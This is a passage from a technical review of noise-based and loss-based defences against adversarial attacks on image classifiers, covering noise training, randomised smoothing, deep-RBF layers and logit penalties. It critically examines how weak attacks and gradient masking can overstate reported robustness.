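In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed training on Gaussian noise. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, while noise covers many. On two-dimensional toy datasets, noise made the network's confidence change more smoothly. But this is easier to achieve in two dimensions than in images. Half of all random directions in a plane lie within 45 degrees of the line along which an attacker would move, whereas a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 89 degrees away from it.

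Their main experiments used a small convolutional network and ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. In one white-box test, they increased the size of an FGSM perturbation in small steps until the prediction changed. Noise training raised accuracy from 52.07% to 73.96% and raised the average distortion from 0.202 to 0.440 of the image's length. A network adversarially trained with FGSM reached only 56.44% accuracy.

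This test is weak evidence for noise training, because an attack that leaves an undefended network with 52% accuracy has missed many adversarial examples. The researchers tried stronger attacks, but only with examples made on a different network. They also do not name the dataset for the white-box comparison. The comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence too, because Goodfellow and colleagues had already obtained far better results from FGSM training on MNIST.

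Zantedeschi and colleagues also found that noise training reduced the average length of the loss gradient on MNIST from 0.0609 to 0.0244. A shorter gradient may mean the loss is flatter around each image, but it does not weaken FGSM directly, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

Training on ten noisy copies of each image makes each pass through the training set take about ten times as long, which is close to the time needed to train against a ten-step attack. Drawing one fresh noisy copy each time an image comes up avoids this slowdown.

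### Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested noise training against 100-step PGD attacks. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They added noise to each training image, with σ drawn at random between zero and an upper limit (0.4 for the ImageNet network). All of these networks also had weight decay, so any benefit from the noise was in addition to any from weight decay.

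Noise training moderately improved robustness to PGD attacks, but adversarial training improved it more on CIFAR-10. Noise training increased the amount of random noise a network could tolerate by more than adversarial training did, but it increased the distance to the nearest error by less.

One limit on noise training is that networks do not fully learn to handle the noise. Ford and colleagues trained networks at a range of noise levels and tested each at the level used in training:

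| Dataset | σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% |

These are accuracies in random noise, without any attack. At σ = 0.15, the CIFAR-10 network classified nearly every noisy training image correctly but got more than a fifth of the noisy test images wrong. It overfitted because the underlying training images were always the same, even though the noise was new in every batch.

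A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand on about 40% of the test images. If the decision boundary is flat, each of these images has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.31, which is well within reach of an L∞ attack at 8/255.

Noise training also made networks less accurate under some other disturbances. On images with altered contrast, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 92.2% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the adversarially trained one and 58.9% for one trained with noise up to σ = 0.1. Raising the noise limit to σ = 0.4 reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 41.5%.

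Even the protection against noise can be fragile. The ImageNet network trained with noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise in a standard benchmark. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the noisy images were JPEG-compressed, a change that people hardly notice. Good results on the noise used in training are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) reports results of this kind.

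Testing accuracy in noise can still help to expose gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that relied on masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence can also fail this test even though it works within its own limits. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network scored 78.2% in noise of σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%. The test is of little use for judging noise training itself, because noise training targets accuracy in noise directly.

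### Why noise works so well on idealised data

Noise training gave much better results in an experiment by Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Their images show a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curves and works out the correct labels, so the researchers could generate as many images as they needed. They trained a 34-layer network on 66 million of them without repeating any, then attacked it with 100 steps of PGD under an L2 limit:

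| Image size | Noise in training | L2 limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 | none | 0.15 | 12.86% |
| 60 × 60 | σ = 0.08 | 0.15 | 92.84% |
| 120 × 120 | yes | 0.15 | 96.50% |
| 120 × 120 | yes | 0.30 | 88.52% |

The network trained without noise classified 98.75% of unaltered images correctly, but the attack still defeated it. Kindermans and Staats explain this by noting that almost all of the adversarial images lie outside the set that the drawing program can produce. When they let the attacker change only the program's settings, so that every attacked image still showed a genuine curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Noise training extends the training data to the region around the genuine images, where PGD had found its examples. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that people also find difficult.

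Resisting attack was easier in this experiment than it is on photographs, for several reasons. The perturbation was short compared with the noise, at 0.15/0.08 = 1.9 standard deviations. If the decision boundary is flat, a network can withstand it by classifying 97% of an image's noisy copies correctly. Spread evenly over the image, the perturbation changes each pixel by 0.0025, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit picture, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 attack allows a change of eight levels.

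The network also had over a thousand times as many training images as CIFAR-10 provides, so it could not memorise a small set and then fail on new images in noise. More training images also raised accuracy on unaltered test images, from 89.35% with about 33,000 to 97.95% with about 2 million.

Higher resolution also makes the task harder. A 120 × 120 image has four times as many pixels as a 60 × 60 image, so an attack needs twice the L2 length to change each pixel by the same amount. With the attack scaled this way, accuracy fell from 92.84% to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats therefore don't expect noise training to work at ever higher resolutions. Photographs can also have ambiguous labels, such as one showing both a dog and a pile of cherries. Kindermans and Staats think that more and cleaner photographs would make noise training somewhat more effective but would not eliminate adversarial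 examples.

### A null result with much longer perturbations

Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products in photographs. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, trained two such detectors, FastFlow and CFA, with Gaussian noise and attacked them with PGD at an L∞ limit of 2/255. They measured performance by AUC, the percentage chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen defective product a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50.

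With noise training, FastFlow had an average AUC of 0.45 under attack and CFA had 2.7 across four product categories, compared with almost zero without it. Both detectors scored above 97 on clean images.

Cao and colleagues chose noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 0.1 so that it would be larger than the attack, which changes each pixel by at most 0.008. The noise is larger pixel by pixel, but their images have 256 × 256 pixels and three colour channels, so the whole perturbation can be 3.5 units long, or 35 times the largest σ. This ratio is even higher than the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' control.

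The result is only indirect evidence about softmax classifiers. Both detectors learn what defect-free products look like, not a list of classes, and both build on networks already trained for another purpose. Noise in the later training may do little to correct weaknesses in those networks.

### Structured noise in a hidden layer

Noise could protect better if more of it pointed in the directions that attacks use. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They first trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy and no noise, then attacked the training images and recorded how the attack changed the activations of the second convolutional layer. They used these changes to calculate a covariance matrix, which records how much the activations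 vary in each direction.

They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, froze the weights up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean images. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with unstructured noise, which has the same strength in every direction, and with no noise. Both kinds of noise had an average variance of 2 per unit. That is large for a network with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. At an L∞ limit of 0.16, average accuracy over ten runs was:

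| Attack | Structured noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

For AutoPGD, a form of PGD from AutoAttack, Preble and colleagues also report accuracies of 0.55 with structured noise, 0.24 with unstructured noise and 0.00 without noise, at a limit of 0.166. Those figures do not fit the ones at 0.16, because such a small increase in the limit should not raise accuracy from 0.33 to 0.55. They are close to the paper's results elsewhere for a limit of 0.10, so the stated limit is probably a mistake.

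The benefit of structured noise also depended on the layer. With noise in the second layer and a limit of 0.10, accuracy under AutoPGD was 0.54 with structured noise and 0.26 with unstructured noise. With noise in the first layer, the accuracies were practically equal, at 0.49 and 0.50.

The structured noise did not depend on knowing the attack in advance. The researchers fitted it to the same attack that they used in the test, but they also derived a covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise, which requires no attack. At a limit of 0.18, noise with this covariance gave an accuracy of 0.33 under AutoPGD, compared with 0.25 for noise fitted to AutoPGD itself. At a limit of 0.04, it did slightly worse, at 0.69 compared with 0.72.

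Plain Gaussian noise on the input, with σ = 0.45, generally protected the network at least as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks. Structured noise was better only against strong ones. Combining structured noise with input noise of σ = 0.25 worked better than either alone, especially against strong attacks. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training still offered more protection, with an accuracy of 0.74 at a PGD limit of 0.1, compared with 0.57 for structured noise.

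### Attacking a network that keeps its noise

Zantedeschi, Ford, Kindermans and their colleagues used noise only in training, so their trained networks always make the same prediction for the same image. Preble and colleagues also kept the input noise on at prediction time, and apparently the hidden-layer noise too, so their predictions for an image can change from one run to the next. This makes attacks and measurements less reliable.

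A gradient attack on such a network computes its direction from one draw of the noise, but the network then classifies the altered image with another draw. Some of the attacker's effort therefore goes into exploiting noise that is no longer there. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n draws:

(1/n) Σ_i ∇ₓL(x; η_i)

where L(x; η_i) is the loss when the network uses the noise η_i. If the random part of a single gradient is four times as large as the useful part, averaging over 20 draws divides it by √20, or about 4.5, and makes it slightly smaller than the useful part. The attack also becomes 20 times as expensive.

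Cao and colleagues measured the difference this makes for their own anomaly detector, which adds noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model trained to do so. Under ordinary PGD at 2/255, the detector had an average AUC of 81.3 over 12 product categories. With 20 draws per gradient, the average fell to 73.9, and the AUC for cashews fell from 72.4 to 51.2, which is close to guessing. Under an L2 attack, the same change lowered the average by less than one point, so the size of the error depends on the attack.

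Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over the noise, so their accuracies may be too high by an unknown amount. Their result for Square Attack raises the same concern, because random variation in the class scores can lead that attack to keep useless changes and discard useful ones. Square Attack did more damage than FGSM without noise but less with it.

Randomness can also make a network look weaker than it is. Suppose a network mislabels an image in 5% of its noise draws. If an evaluator runs the network on that image 20 times and counts any error as a successful attack, the chance of recording a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, even if the attacker changes nothing. A fair evaluation has to use a fixed number of draws for each prediction and apply the same rule to clean and attacked images.

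### Randomised smoothing

Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies solves part of this problem and makes it possible to prove that no small perturbation can change the result. This method is called randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier g, as defined in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), returns the class that an ordinary classifier f predicts most often when its input contains Gaussian noise:

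g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the vote cannot change within a certain L2 distance of x, the certified radius. *Position* (2025) gives the radius as

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations. Nobody can calculate the two class probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies of the input and allows for sampling error.

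Suppose σ = 0.25, and the sample shows with high confidence that at least 90% of the noisy copies of an image receive the label "cat" and at most 5% the label "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, so R = 0.125 × 2.93 = 0.37. No change to the image of L2 length below 0.37 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The proof is simplest with two classes. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, all its noisy copies move with it. The share that f classifies correctly falls furthest when the boundary of f is flat and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The share then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The majority vote changes when this share reaches one half, at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

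This equals the distance to a flat boundary, but for the smoothed classifier it is a guaranteed minimum whatever the boundary's shape. The guarantee does not cover f itself, which may still misclassify a clean image after a much smaller change. Training with noise and then using a single prediction without noise therefore gives no certificate.

The guarantee is expensive, because each vote requires many passes through the network. More passes also increase the radius only slowly. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, a finite sample cannot show that p_A equals 1. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that a sample can certify is:

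| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Smoothing also depends on noise in training, because a network trained only on clean images often fails on noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and an L1 radius of 0.5, this was 69.8% with noise in training and 10.2% without, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

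The paper's own method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around each image. It reaches 86.1% at the same radius and 81.0% at a radius of 3, where the earlier method with noise training reaches 29.2%. The noise and norm differ from those in the Gaussian case, so these figures cannot be compared directly with L2 certificates.

For Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, Cao and colleagues give results for a smoothed version of their anomaly detector. On images of bottles, they obtained these certified AUCs:

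| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 |

Weak noise cannot certify a large radius, but strong noise hides the defects the detector is meant to detect. The best noise level depends on the images. On pictures of metal grids, the certified AUC at σ = 0.25 was still 98.2 at a radius of 0.2.

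A certificate is a lower bound, so a smoothed classifier may do better against actual attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested this for a system that detects attacks on computer networks, with σ = 0.25 and a vote over 20 noisy copies. The system's measured robustness was above its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. But the adversarial examples were built on another model, and white-box attacks would probably have narrowed the gap. The comparison also pairs L∞ attacks with L2 certificates of the same numerical size. A perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.15 can have a much larger L2 norm, so the certificates do not cover all of these attacks.

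### Noise within adversarial training

Preble and colleagues describe two methods that combine noise with adversarial training. Parametric noise injection, which Rakin, He and Fan proposed in 2018, adds independent noise to each weight or activation. Coloured noise injection, which Zheltonozhskii and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds noise to the weights and allows the noise on different weights to be correlated. In both methods, training adjusts the noise along with the network.

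If the strength of the noise is learned, training can shrink it towards zero, because noise usually raises the loss on clean images. Training on attacked images can counteract this, because noise may lower the loss on them in two ways. It may help to move the boundary away from the images, or it may only spoil the gradients that the training attack uses. The second effect lowers the training loss but gives no protection against an attacker who averages over the noise.

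If a noise-trained network is more accurate under attack than one given adversarial training alone, the result is convincing only if the attack averages its gradients over many samples of the noise. It would also help to repeat the attack with the noise switched off. If accuracy stays high, the noise has probably improved the trained weights. If accuracy collapses, the noise may have been protecting the network mainly by disrupting the attack. The network may also have come to depend on noise for its ordinary predictions. Measuring its accuracy on clean images without noise would test this.

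## Changing the loss function or the output layer

The penalty from input noise fades as a softmax classifier becomes confident, and cross-entropy always rewards more confidence. Other losses and output layers limit that confidence, and several researchers have combined them with noise during training. Some reported robustness close to or above that of adversarial training, but many of these gains shrank or vanished under stronger attacks.

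### Distances in place of logits

Habib Zadeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of an image classifier. An ordinary last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's features, which are the outputs of the layer before it. A weighted sum keeps growing as the features move away from the decision boundary, so the network can be very confident about feature values far from those of any training image. A deep-RBF network (RBF stands for radial basis function, a function of distance) instead measures how far the features f(x) are from a centre for each class:

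d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ f(x) + b_k‖_p^p

Training adjusts the matrix A_k and the vector b_k, and p is 1 or 2. If p = 2 and A_k is the identity matrix, d_k is the squared Euclidean distance from f(x) to the point −b_k. The network predicts the class with the smallest d_k, unless that d_k exceeds a threshold T, in which case it gives no label.

A softmax classifier can also reject an image when its highest class probability is low. In a two-dimensional example, this rule rejected only points near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier still assigned high probabilities to points far from the data. The deep-RBF network rejected points in both regions.

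Habib Zadeh and colleagues compared three losses for an image with correct class y:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Metric-learning | d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j) |
| Soft metric-learning | d_y + Σ_{j≠y} log(1 + exp(λ − d_j)) |
| LeNet5 | d_y + log(exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j)) |

The metric-learning, LeNet5 and soft metric-learning losses all pull the image towards its own class centre and away from the others, with a margin set by λ. The metric-learning loss (the paper's "ML loss") is not a likelihood. The LeNet5 loss, named after a 1998 network for reading digits, is a maximum-likelihood loss, because it is the cross-entropy of a softmax whose logits are the negative distances to the class centres, plus an extra "none of these" class with a fixed logit of −λ. The soft metric-learning loss is the negative log of a quantity that the researchers treat as a probability, but these quantities don't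 sum to one over the classes, so it is a likelihood loss only in a looser sense. Their plain convolutional network (CNN), with softmax and cross-entropy, is the ordinary maximum-likelihood case.

Suppose the distances are 1, 5 and 9, the first class is correct, and λ = 6. The metric-learning loss is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the soft version is 2.36. The LeNet5 loss is only 0.025 because the correct class is clearly the nearest. The metric-learning loss can still fall by 1 if the distance to the correct class falls to 0, and by another 1 if the distance to the second class rises to 6.

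This difference should affect how well noise works. If an image is exactly at its class centre, noise shifts each component of A_yᵀf(x) + b_y up or down, and either shift increases the distance. With p = 1 and small noise, each component adds about 0.8σ times the length of its gradient to the average loss, however well the network classifies the image. Under the LeNet5 loss, as under ordinary cross-entropy, the noise penalty fades once the correct class is well ahead of the others.

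### Noise in the deep-RBF experiments

Habib Zadeh and colleagues trained all the networks on MNIST with Adam. Each network had the same two convolutional layers, ten features and two batch normalisation layers. The deep-RBF networks used p = 1, two components per class and λ = 550. Without rejection, the deep-RBF network with the metric-learning loss classified 99.22% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.06% for the CNN. The researchers then set the rejection threshold for the deep-RBF networks so that clean accuracy fell to 98% or 95%, while the CNN could not reject images.

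They attacked the first 100 test images with Foolbox's default settings, trying all nine wrong labels as targets for each image. The table gives the average number of targets reached per image, then the root-mean-square distortion of the successful attacks. The deep-RBF rows use the 98% threshold, the noise had σ = 0.2, and the L2 coefficient was 0.05.

| Network | Targets, FGSM | Targets, IGSA | Targets, GA | Distortion, IGSA | Distortion, L-BFGS |
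|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-RBF, metric-learning loss | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| The same, with noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.213 | 0.116 |
| The same, with L2 penalty | 0.96 | 3.42 | 0.81 | 0.139 | – |
| Deep-RBF, LeNet5 loss | 1.80 | 2.15 | 1.41 | 0.127 | – |
| The same, with noise | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.149 | – |
| CNN | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| CNN, with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 | 0.102 | 0.075 |

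Habib Zadeh and colleagues concluded that noise makes deep-RBF networks, but not the CNN, much more robust. The target counts support the claim about deep-RBF networks. Under IGSA, noise cut the count from 3.93 to 0.76 with the metric-learning loss and from 4.86 to 0.96 with the soft version. It only halved the count with the LeNet5 loss, which fits the argument about fading penalties. Under GA, however, noise helped slightly more with the LeNet5 loss, which does not fit that argument.

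The claim about the CNN is much weaker. Noise raised the CNN's IGSA count from 1.03 to 1.16, but it also doubled the distortion the attack needed. With noise, L-BFGS, which steers towards the target label, needed 53% more distortion on the CNN and 61% more on the deep-RBF network. By this measure, noise helped both networks about equally.

The target count is misleading because Foolbox's versions of FGSM, IGSA and GA do not steer towards the target. On a CNN, the path away from the correct class soon enters a wrong class, so a count close to 1 can mean that the attack fooled the network on nearly every image. If noise in training moves the boundaries outwards, the attack has to go further and may pass through more classes, which raises the count even though the network has become harder to fool.

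One result does support a difference between the two networks. The researchers started L-BFGS from 200 images of random noise and measured the distortion needed to obtain a chosen label. Training with noise raised the required distortion from 0.040 to 0.089 for the deep-RBF network but lowered it from 0.019 to 0.010 for the CNN. However, this test measures how a network treats meaningless images, so it is only indirect evidence about altered digits.

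### The L2 penalty in the deep-RBF experiments

Habib Zadeh and colleagues also concluded that weight decay makes deep-RBF networks less robust than no regularisation at all. With the L2 penalty, the FGSM count rose from 0.79 to 0.96 and the GA count from 0.60 to 0.81, while the IGSA count fell from 3.93 to 3.42. The pattern was the same at the 95% threshold. But the successful IGSA changes were smaller with the penalty, so even the IGSA result is mixed.

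These differences are small and come from one network, one coefficient and 100 images. The researchers observed that two deep-RBF networks with identical settings can have different adversarial examples because their initial weights differed. Without repeated runs, the FGSM and GA results might partly reflect chance.

They never tried the L2 penalty on the CNN, and there is reason not to expect the same outcome there. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, and an L2 penalty opposes this growth. The metric-learning loss, by contrast, stops falling with distance once the wrong centres are more than λ away. Halving A_k and b_k halves every distance when p = 1, so a penalty on these weights works against the margin of 550 that the loss requires. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about weight decay in classifiers trained by maximum likelihood.

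### What rejection does to the comparison

An attack on the deep-RBF network counts as a failure if the network rejects the altered image, but the CNN has to label every image. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the distance outputs with the effect of being allowed to reject images. Rejection also lowers the deep-RBF network's clean accuracy by about four points at the 95% threshold, and an attacker who only wants to stop a machine from reading a document succeeds whenever the network rejects the page. A fairer comparison would also let the CNN reject images, with a threshold that lowers its clean accuracy by the same amount.

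Rejection also weakens the attacks. Pushing an image away from its class centre tends to move its features into the empty space between centres, where the network rejects it. In the untargeted runs, the network rejected most of the altered images. An attacker who knew about the threshold would instead reduce the distance to the target's centre, d_t, until it fell below T. L-BFGS comes closest to this, and it often found an adversarial example. Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that many of these images had started to look like the target digit, so some might fool people too. Without noise, the average change had an L2 length of 2.0 for the deep-RBF network and 1.4 for the CNN. By this measure the deep-RBF network has an advantage, but a far smaller one than the untargeted results suggest.

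Even these averages are uncertain. On the same network, tightening the threshold from 98% to 95% lowered the average L-BFGS distortion from 0.072 to 0.063. Any image that passes the tighter threshold also passes the looser one, so tightening it cannot make the smallest successful change to an image smaller. The average probably fell because the attack failed on the hardest images, which were then left out of the average, or because the search at the looser threshold missed smaller changes.

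A similar design was much easier to fool once the attack was adapted to it. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1. They trained a network with mean squared error loss to output the correct class's codeword, and took the class whose codeword was nearest to the output as the prediction. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack assumes that the largest logit determines the label, which isn't true of this network, and it produced the target class on only 0.6% of MNIST images. When the researchers rewrote the attack to use distances to the codewords, it succeeded on 71.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the success rate from 36.8% to 85.9%.

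The true success rate should be even higher, because this attack has no limit on distortion and a large enough change can turn any image into a real picture of the target class. Each remaining failure therefore means that the search missed a change that would work, although fooling this network may still require more distortion than fooling an ordinary one.

Saito and Roy also tried mean squared error with an ordinary softmax output. All their networks had clean accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10. Two iterated gradient-sign attacks with the same L∞ limit of 0.1 gave very different results:

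| Network | Accuracy, 40 steps of 0.01 | Accuracy, 10 steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Softmax, mean squared error | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| Codewords, mean squared error | 83.9% | 39.0% |

The limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. If the 83.9% were real, this network would be far more robust than the best adversarially trained ones. The longer attack with smaller steps did much less damage than the shorter one, which suggests that PGD got stuck and that gradient masking accounts for much of the apparent robustness.

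More recent distance-based layers address the growth of the weights. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) replaces logits with Euclidean distances. In small test problems, the weight norm levelled off with this loss but grew without limit with cross-entropy. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends this to other distances and proves that the loss has a minimum at finite weights. Multiplying all the distances by the same factor leaves this loss unchanged, so training can't lower it just by scaling them up. That removes one reason for using weight decay, but a bounded weight norm doesn't by itself put the decision boundary further from the images.

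### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Label smoothing and logit squeezing keep softmax and cross-entropy but discourage large logits. With K classes, label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and gives each of the others α/K. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show that this amounts to adding a penalty to cross-entropy:

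L(x, y) + (α/K) Σ_{k≠y} (z_y − z_k)

The penalty grows with the gap between the correct logit and the others, while the cross-entropy term shrinks, so the total loss is lowest at a finite gap. With ten classes, this gap is 4.5 when α = 0.1 and 0.75 when α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, the target probabilities are 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced logit squeezing, which adds β‖z‖ to the loss, where ‖z‖ is the norm of all the logits in a batch. Unlike weight decay, logit squeezing penalises the logits directly, so batch normalisation cannot cancel its effect.

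Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, used a linear estimate to explain when such penalties should help. Treating the logits as linear near an image, they estimated the L∞ change needed to move it from class y to class k as

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

If the logit gap is 5 and the gradient difference has an L1 norm of 100, the estimate is 0.05. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the gap to 0.5 and the norm to 10, so the estimate is still 0.05. A penalty on the logits helps only if it shrinks the gradient difference more than it shrinks the gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training does this. On MNIST, label smoothing alone reduced both the gap and the gradient difference, and left the network slightly less robust by this estimate. When they also added Gaussian noise to the training images, the gradient differences fell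 sharply.

Their explanation is that noise extends the effect of the penalty to inputs just outside the set of real images, where adversarial examples lie. Another possible explanation is that smoothing preserves the noise penalty, which normally fades as one probability approaches 1. Smoothing holds the correct class's probability at, say, 0.19, so noise keeps penalising differences between the logit gradients throughout training.

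The combination gave striking results on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.3:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, σ = 0.5 | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| Label smoothing only, α = 0.2 | 99.4% | 0% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Logit squeezing only, β = 2 | 64.1% | 0% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

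Shafahi and colleagues also trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with weight decay throughout. Logit squeezing with β = 10 and noise of σ = 30/255 gave 90.5% accuracy on clean images and 49.7% under the more damaging of two 20-step PGD attacks at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% and 45.8% and took far more computation to train.

These figures are surprisingly high for noise of this size. The CIFAR-10 perturbation can reach an L2 length of 1.74, or about 15σ, and the MNIST one can reach 17σ. Training with noise alone does little to keep the boundary that far away. The logit penalties would have to account for most of the extra distance, unless the attacks missed adversarial examples.

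### Stronger attacks on logit penalties

Shafahi and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network for gradient masking. Repeating PGD from nine random starting points lowered its accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%, and an attack with no limit on distortion reduced it to zero. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy more, from 49.7% to 40.9%. They acknowledged that the network was then less robust than the adversarially trained one, but considered the decline modest and the loss around the images smooth.

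Some of their other results look more suspicious. For a network with label smoothing of 0.95 and noise of σ = 40/255, accuracy was 46.8% when PGD used the cross-entropy loss but 19.3% when it used the difference between logits. The network and the distortion limit were the same, so more than half of the images on which the cross-entropy attack failed had an adversarial example within the limit.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested logit squeezing with noise against much stronger attacks. They searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps, then restarted PGD many times and counted an attack on an image as successful if any run fooled the classifier. The last column shows the results for MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 10,000 restarts, and for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255 and 100 restarts.

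| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing and noise | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack and worse under the strongest one. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, where PGD can stop without reaching an adversarial example. Success then depends on the starting point, so nine restarts are a weak test for this kind of masking. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, nine restarts find one less than 1% of the time, while 10,000 restarts find one almost every time.

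The gradient-free attack SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed inputs, was not enough to expose the problem either. It left the MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks, which were smaller and used weaker squeezing than the best runs of Shafahi and colleagues. The drop to 1.7% therefore doesn't prove that the larger CIFAR-10 networks would drop as far. But it shows that a 20-step attack can greatly overstate the robustness of this combination, and there is no good reason to accept the 49.7% as it stands.

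Label smoothing without noise has produced similar results. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that it generally improved robustness to FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and other attacks. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, obtained more than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack without training on adversarial examples. Smoothing reduced the range of the logits from about 20 to about 1.2. Even a smoothing strength of 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, which is hard to explain by a real change in the position of the decision boundary.

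Fu and colleagues went on to test a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with α = 0.9 against a range of attacks at 8/255:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoPGD on cross-entropy | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.1% |

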